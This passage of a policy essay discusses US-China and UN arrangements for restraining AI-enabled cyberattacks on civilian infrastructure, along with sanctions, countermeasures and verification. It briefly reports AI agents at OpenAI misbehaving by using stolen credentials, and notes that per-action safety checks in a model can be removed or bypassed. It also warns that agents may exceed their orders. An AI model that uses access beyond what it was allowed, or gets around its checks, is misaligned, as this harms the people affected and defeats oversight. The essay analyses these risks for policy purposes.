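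The September agreement is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. Like their proposal, it combines an exchange of views with a way to make contact in an emergency. It also has the beginnings of Triolo's crisis mechanism, but not his red lines.

AI companies could instead do most of the policing themselves. They can see what their agents do and close an account within minutes, while a diplomatic note may take days. The White House Accord follows this approach inside the United States. However, its signatories are all American, and a company can make promises only about its own conduct. OpenAI cannot promise, for example, that the NSA will stay out of a Chinese power station. American companies would also have to share warnings with competitors in China, which the US government accuses of copying their models. Self-policing could provide early warnings and records to support an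 agreement between governments, but it cannot replace one.

Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, has proposed building the checks into the technology. As Thomas Friedman described the idea in the *New York Times* in September 2025, every AI system would contain an "adjudicator" that would check each action before the system carried it out. The adjudicator would apply the laws of the country concerned and, where those laws did not cover the action, widely shared moral principles. The United States and China would develop the adjudicator together and require it in products sold in their markets.

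Checking actions as they happen works better for agents than testing them before release, because the agents at OpenAI misbehaved in ways that nobody had tested for. An adjudicator might have stopped them when they first used stolen credentials. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove or bypass the adjudicator, and a state would presumably leave it out of agents built for attack. Each government would also have to trust software that its rival helped write and that runs inside its most sensitive systems. Mundie's design could reduce accidents and crime involving commercial products, but it would do little about deliberate attacks by states.

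### What each track could carry

The Global Mechanism and the US-China talks differ most in who takes part. The Mechanism includes countries that suffer attacks but have few hackers or AI companies of their own. It also includes Russia, which Western governments blame for the Ukrainian blackouts, NotPetya and the attack on Poland. Even a perfect US-China agreement would not have covered those attacks. It might have covered Volt Typhoon and the 2025 espionage campaign, and it would bind the two countries whose companies make nearly all of the most capable models.

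The bilateral track is much faster. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May and on an incident channel in September, while the Mechanism will not reach its first review conference until about 2030. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would double about nine or ten times between the July plenary and that conference. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but even a much slower rate would leave the UN discussing outdated tools. But the speed of the bilateral track depends on two leaders who like meeting each other. The experts whom Biden and Putin appointed in 2021 also made quick progress, until Russia invaded Ukraine.

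| Rule | What the Global Mechanism could plausibly do | What the US-China talks could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| No peacetime attacks on civilian infrastructure | Agree on sectors that every state regards as critical, and make norm (f) more precise | Rule out attacks on a few targets, such as hospitals, or attacks that no human has approved |
| Containment of self-propagating software | Describe uncontrolled spread as irresponsible | Extend "human control" to mean that someone can always stop the agent |
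| No shelter for proxies | Agree on how to notify another state and what reply to expect | Build on existing police cooperation against online fraud |
| Independent investigation | Exchange views; any accused state could block a standing body | Answer questions about an incident, without an outside investigator |
| Standards for high-risk AI models | Little, if states leave AI models to other UN bodies | Compare testing methods, and later agree on shared tests |

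The Mechanism is a better place than the US-China talks to negotiate the rule on proxies, because gangs rent servers wherever they are cheap and the victim may need help from any government. The UN has kept a directory of national contact points since 2024, and delegates discussed it at the July plenary. States could use the directory to send notices about ransomware gangs if they agreed on what a notice should contain and how quickly to answer it. They could do this without settling whether due diligence is a binding duty.

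The US-China talks are the better place to set model standards. Each government can give orders to its own developers, and a shared test would cover most of the models that matter even if no other country joined. But other countries would have to accept a standard they had no part in writing. China has some reason to care, because it presents itself as their advocate. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that the UN should play the central role in governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

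Neither the UN Global Mechanism nor the US-China talks are well suited to setting up independent investigations. The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so an accused state has a veto, and the US-China talks are private and include no independent party. A smaller group of willing states could set up an investigator without waiting for the others, but its findings would be dismissed as partisan.

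A commitment between the US and China can spread to other countries. Two months after their 2015 accord on commercial espionage, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, adopted much the same commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could issue a short statement that no AI agent should operate inside a hospital's or power station's network without a person able to stop it, which would fit what both have already said about human control. Other G20 members could then join it, and the Global Mechanism could take it up at its plenary in 2027. The statement would leave out most of what the minimum rules require, and both countries could keep their hidden access to each other's utilities, but it would be the first commitment by either leader to apply human control to a cyber operation against civilians.

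## Whether the rules could be verified and enforced

A promise to keep AI agents out of hospital networks would restrain a state only if others could detect violations and punish them. Often they can detect a violation but fail to punish it. In 2024 American investigators uncovered Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign inside American telephone companies, and in January 2025 the Biden administration sanctioned one Chinese firm over it. According to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), the Trump administration then halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, which it blamed for the campaign, because it did not want to lose the trade truce.

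For the five rules, the answers look roughly like this:

| Rule | Can others see a breach? | Can they make it costly? |
|---|---|---|
| No peacetime attacks on civilian infrastructure | Disruption shows at once, though naming the attacker may take months. Hidden access can last for years, and its purpose is arguable | Disruption can bring sanctions and countermeasures. Hidden access has so far brought mainly public blame |
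| Containment of self-propagating software | Yes, because the worm leaves copies on victims' machines | Yes in principle, because every victim state can act. Russia has paid no compensation for NotPetya |
| No shelter for proxies | Partly. A missed deadline is visible, but inability can look like refusal | Sanctions can reach the gang and its suppliers. Countermeasures against the host state require a binding duty |
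| Independent investigation | Yes, a refusal is obvious | Barely, beyond embarrassment |
| Standards for high-risk AI models | Anyone can test a published model. Checking a closed model, or the security of its weights, takes the developer's help | Fines and market bans work at home. Abroad, states can mostly only withhold chips or market access |

### Blame and criminal charges

A public accusation is the easiest penalty to impose. Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat* that seven governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Exposure does change how hackers work. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, describes a group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in 2014. The group kept hacking but became more careful, and some of its new tools were harder to detect.

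Criminal charges add names and evidence. After charging five Chinese officers in 2014, the US Justice Department brought or unsealed 23 more sets of charges by 2020, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). The defendants came from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Few such defendants reach an American court. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped hackers steal plans for American military aircraft, reached one only because he was living in Canada, where police could arrest him. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

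Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, call the charges against Chinese hackers a "magnificent failure". A charged hacker cannot travel freely, while China may gain secrets worth billions of dollars. They also think that accusing without punishing can do harm, because it signals to other governments that the United States cannot protect itself or won't retaliate. The best evidence against their view is that the 2014 charges may have helped produce the US-China accord of 2015. James Lewis, an American cyber policy specialist whom Goldsmith and Williams quote, said in November 2015 that the charges had worked better in China than anyone had hoped.

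### Sanctions

The EU created its cyber sanctions in May 2019 and first used them on 30 July 2020, against six people and three organisations. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020) says that the measures froze their assets, barred the individuals from travelling to the EU and forbade Europeans to send them money. The listings covered NotPetya, WannaCry, the attempted attack on the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague, and Operation Cloud Hopper, a Chinese espionage campaign. The EU insists that listing a hacker is not the same as holding a state responsible. This probably makes it easier for member states to agree on sanctions, but it also makes Russia less accountable.

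The listings often came late. The EU listed a GRU unit over NotPetya three years after the worm's release, partly because it had no legal basis to do so earlier. By the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the EU took five years to act over the 2015 attack on the German parliament and more than four over attacks on Estonia in 2020. It has become faster, and less than seven months after the attack on Poland it blamed Russia's FSB and sanctioned nine people and four organisations. Zagaris (2026), in *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*, notes that this was the first time the EU and Britain had imposed cyber sanctions at the same time.

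There is little public evidence that these measures have prevented attacks. In May 2026 the EU's list contained only 19 people and seven organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. GRU officers are also unlikely to keep savings in the EU, where they could be frozen. Sanctions on the businesses that hackers rely on look more promising. The July list included Media Land, a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. Such a company needs customers, payment services and connections to foreign networks, and sanctions can cut off some of each.

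The United States has repeatedly put trade ahead of action against China. In 2018 the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, reportedly blocked sanctions over a large hacking campaign because he feared they would derail trade talks. In 2025 the United States halted sanctions over Salt Typhoon. In 2026, before a planned meeting between the two presidents, the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in data centres, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Shelving these measures shows the same reluctance, although they were not penalties for a particular attack. Penalties on China also risk harming the United States, because China can hurt American companies in return.

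### Countermeasures

Countermeasures, unlike travel bans, are lawful only as a response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set these conditions:

- The other state must really have broken an obligation owed to the state that responds.
- The purpose must be to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it.
- The victim must first demand that it comply, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate. In an emergency the victim may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice.
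- The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must end once the other state has complied.

Eric Talbot Jensen, who helped draft the *Tallinn Manual*, explains in AFCEA's *International Agreements Guard Against Illegal Cyber Weapons* that a state may answer a cyber violation by non-cyber means, and a non-cyber violation by cyber means. The response also need not target the agency responsible. For example, if Poland could show which obligation Russia had broken, it could withhold money it owed the Russian state until Russia paid for the controllers it had ruined.

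Small states may need help enforcing the rules, since a countermeasure by Estonia would have little effect on Russia. Estonia argued in 2019 that allies could take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France rejected the idea the same year. It is hard to judge whether countermeasures change behaviour in cyberspace, because governments have rarely, if ever, publicly described their own cyber operations as countermeasures.

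### Withholding chips and models

The United States also controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, which China wants. It could in principle allow more sales when China follows a rule and fewer when it doesn't, but the controls have gaps. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services, without importing any hardware. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite both cases in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* but still prefer export controls to a treaty.

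Withholding chips from a country can enforce a rule only if the country can get them by complying. If the United States denies China chips whatever China does, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, China gains nothing by behaving better. Selling China chips for unrelated reasons also weakens the threat to withhold them. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that in December 2025 President Trump allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. China then had reason to conclude that its access to chips depended more on trade terms than on its hackers' conduct.

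Denying a user access to closed models is quicker, but the user can switch to an open-weight model and so loses only whatever advantage closed models have over open ones.

### The US-China accord of 2015

The best test of a cyber promise between rivals came in September 2015. That summer, news reports suggested that the Obama administration was about to sanction Chinese companies and officials for stealing trade secrets. Sanctions would have spoiled President Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai.

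China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms:

- Neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage.
- Each would answer requests for information about malicious activity, and help investigate attacks coming from its territory.
- Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, with a hotline for problems that arose between meetings.
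- Both welcomed the UN report that contained the norms of 2015, and agreed to set up a group of experts to discuss norms further.

The accord had no inspectors and no stated penalty. It also left ordinary espionage alone.

Negotiators had discussed a pledge much closer to the first minimum rule. Days before the summit, Roll Call's *U.S., China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* quoted a *New York Times* report that each country might promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. The published terms left out that promise and included only the general welcome for the UN report. The pledge would still have allowed each side to keep hidden access to the other's power grid, because it covered only the use of cyberweapons.

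Chinese intrusions did fall, but most of the decline seems to have come before the accord of September 2015. FireEye examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it linked to China, 182 of them into American networks. It counted more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Almost half of the fall had therefore happened by July 2015, and FireEye saw a further drop in the run-up to Xi's visit that September. The threat of sanctions, the summit and the accord all came between July 2015 and May 2016, so these monthly figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

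Observers offered several explanations:

- **American pressure.** Public exposure, the 2014 charges and the threat of sanctions may have persuaded Xi that commercial theft cost too much.
- **Chinese reforms.** Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from hacking for private profit. Goldsmith, writing in Lawfare about FireEye's report, read it as giving these reforms the main role.
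- **Better concealment.** China may have moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security.
- **Other targets.** Some groups turned from the United States towards China's neighbours.

Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, admits that FireEye, his employer, may have missed intrusions. But its customers included more than half of the 500 largest American companies, and he doubts that theft on the earlier scale could have continued unnoticed. The other explanations are fairly consistent with each other. Xi already wanted tighter control of his hackers, so a promise to Obama was a smaller concession, and it spared him an embarrassing visit.

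The hacking never stopped completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Whether these break-ins violated the accord depended on what China did with the data. Navigation software, for example, can be useful to both an army and a carmaker. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of blatant breaches.

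The duty to help investigators was easier to check. Goldsmith and Williams report that, before charging three employees of a Chinese security firm in 2017, American officials asked China for assistance and received "no meaningful response". The United States had to show only that it had asked and that China had not properly answered; it did not have to prove a motive.

By 2018 the accord was failing. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that the US Trade Representative said China had violated it. Rob Joyce of the NSA agreed that November, but he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically", according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have meant all along to keep stealing without getting caught, or that it may have seen little reason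 to keep its word once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

Even so, the United States may have had less commercial theft for a year or two in return for promising not to do something it said it didn't do. The arguments about intent that the accord raised would recur under a ban on pre-positioning, but mostly not under a ban on disruption.

### A simple model of compliance

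Suppose that an attack is worth 10 units to a state, and that other states would impose a penalty worth 40 if they identified it as the attacker. If the state weighs nothing else, it complies when

chance of being identified × penalty > gain.

The chance must therefore exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. If AI agents leave fewer clues and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. These numbers are invented to illustrate why harder attribution calls for heavier penalties.

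This model assumes that the victim always punishes and never blames the wrong state. It also considers only one attack. Relaxing each assumption separately raises the necessary penalty:

| Assumption | Condition for compliance, with a 20 per cent chance of identification | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.2 × penalty > 10 | 50 |
| Victims impose the penalty only half the time | 0.5 × 0.2 × penalty > 10 | 100 |
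| A state that complies still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly punished | (0.2 − 0.05) × penalty > 10 | about 67 |
| The state makes five attacks but suffers at most one penalty | (1 − 0.8⁵) × penalty > 50 | about 74 |

The second row resembles American policy towards China, in which a penalty may disappear during trade talks. The third gives another reason for independent investigation. A state that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to behave, so investigators strengthen a rule by clearing the innocent as well as by catching the guilty. The last row matters most for AI agents, which make extra attacks easy to launch. In that row the state has a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but a single penalty of 50 wouldn't deter it. Penalties would have to grow with the number of attacks.

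Defence reduces the attacker's gain. If backups and manual controls halve it to 5, a penalty just above 25 is enough to deter an attack in the basic model, even with the lower chance of identification.

The model still leaves out a lot. Leaders don't know the true odds, and an intelligence agency may take risks that its government would refuse. A penalty can hurt the state that imposes it or provoke retaliation. The gain from pre-positioning also depends on whether there is a war, and a government that expects one may accept almost any peacetime penalty.

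### The case against agreements

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI agreement would restrain only the honest side. They expect American companies to mostly comply because American courts and officials enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that its own members did not comply. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and slowing the leader would help it catch up.

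Biological weapons are perhaps the strongest example for their side. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly built an enormous programme, and Western governments had no detailed inside account of it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. An AI system would be easier to hide than a weapons laboratory. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing email, and an inspector would see no difference in the machines. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government. They say Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on conversations one of them had with it.

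They also draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that rivals hostile enough to need arms control would never agree on limits that mattered. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* is more favorable to international rules but predicts that they will have limited effect while the main AI powers are unwilling to accept real constraints.

A different objection comes from persistent engagement, the doctrine that US Cyber Command adopted in 2018. Its supporters note that rivals' networks are always connected and always contain flaws. They argue that a threat to retaliate later cannot stop thousands of small intrusions, so American forces should confront hackers continuously by disrupting their servers, exposing their tools and helping allies find them. The Pentagon called this "defend forward" in its 2018 strategy. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, the political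 scientists who did most to develop the theory, expect rivals to learn from repeated contact which actions bring a strong response. Limits would then emerge from experience, without a signed agreement.

Cyber Command reportedly put this into practice on the day of the 2018 congressional elections, when it cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda. In 2020 it reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that ransomware gangs used, though the operators soon began to rebuild it.

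The record since then is mixed. By February 2024, Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American networks for at least five years, almost the whole life of the doctrine, so constant contest evidently did not keep the hackers out. They also haven't switched anything off, which is consistent both with the two sides having learned where the limits were and with China waiting for a war. Goldsmith and Williams noted in 2018 that there was no public evidence of how well disruption worked, and that it risked retaliation. Unwritten limits also depend on each side understanding what the other meant by an action, and an AI agent that exceeds its orders may send a message that nobody intended.

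### The case for narrow rules

Porter would address the verification problem by limiting behaviour rather than tools. He points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, including some on hacking software. Many hackers now use administrative programs built into Windows, which export controls can't keep from them. General-purpose AI models present the same problem on a larger scale. But an investigator can see that someone has wiped a power company's computers without knowing how many models a country has. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore much stronger against limits on AI models than against a ban on causing blackouts.

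Private companies can supply some of the evidence. Porter thinks FireEye's figures helped the 2015 accord survive for a time, because they showed a broad decline in break-ins that arguments over individual cases might otherwise have obscured. His company sold that kind of information, so he had an interest in saying so. FireEye could also tell Americans a good deal about Chinese hacking, but it could not reassure China that the United States was keeping its side of the bargain. Chinese security companies would have to do that, and neither government trusts the other's companies much.

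Unequal compliance matters most when a rule requires a state to give up something it values. If the United States does not intend to shut down Chinese hospitals in peacetime, it loses almost nothing by promising not to, even if China cheats. It would lose much more by giving up hidden access to Chinese networks while China kept its access to American ones. The sceptics are therefore right about the stricter infrastructure ban, unless someone finds a way to verify that both sides comply.

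In Dodge and Hochberg's own example of Germany after the First World War, enforcement failed for a different reason. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but those governments lacked the will to respond. Enforcement went better after 1983, when American satellites spotted a huge radar station in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States complained for years and tied further arms agreements to the dispute, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the station. The station's size made it hard to deny. A blackout or a runaway worm would also be hard to deny, but a stolen password or an untested model would be easier to hide, as a secret laboratory is.

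Narrow rules are also compatible with much of persistent engagement. Cyber Command can disable a ransomware gang's server without touching a hospital. With a written limit, both sides would know in advance what will bring a strong response, which is safer than finding out by experiment, especially when AI agents act faster than officials can explain themselves. The two approaches conflict over pre-positioning, because American forces cannot easily disrupt hackers at the source without first getting into foreign networks.

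States could make penalties less dependent on current politics by agreeing on a minimum response when they adopt the rule. For example, they might promise to publish a joint finding within six months of a serious breach and to sanction the companies that supplied the attackers. A government could still break that promise for the sake of a trade deal, but its partners would know it had done so.
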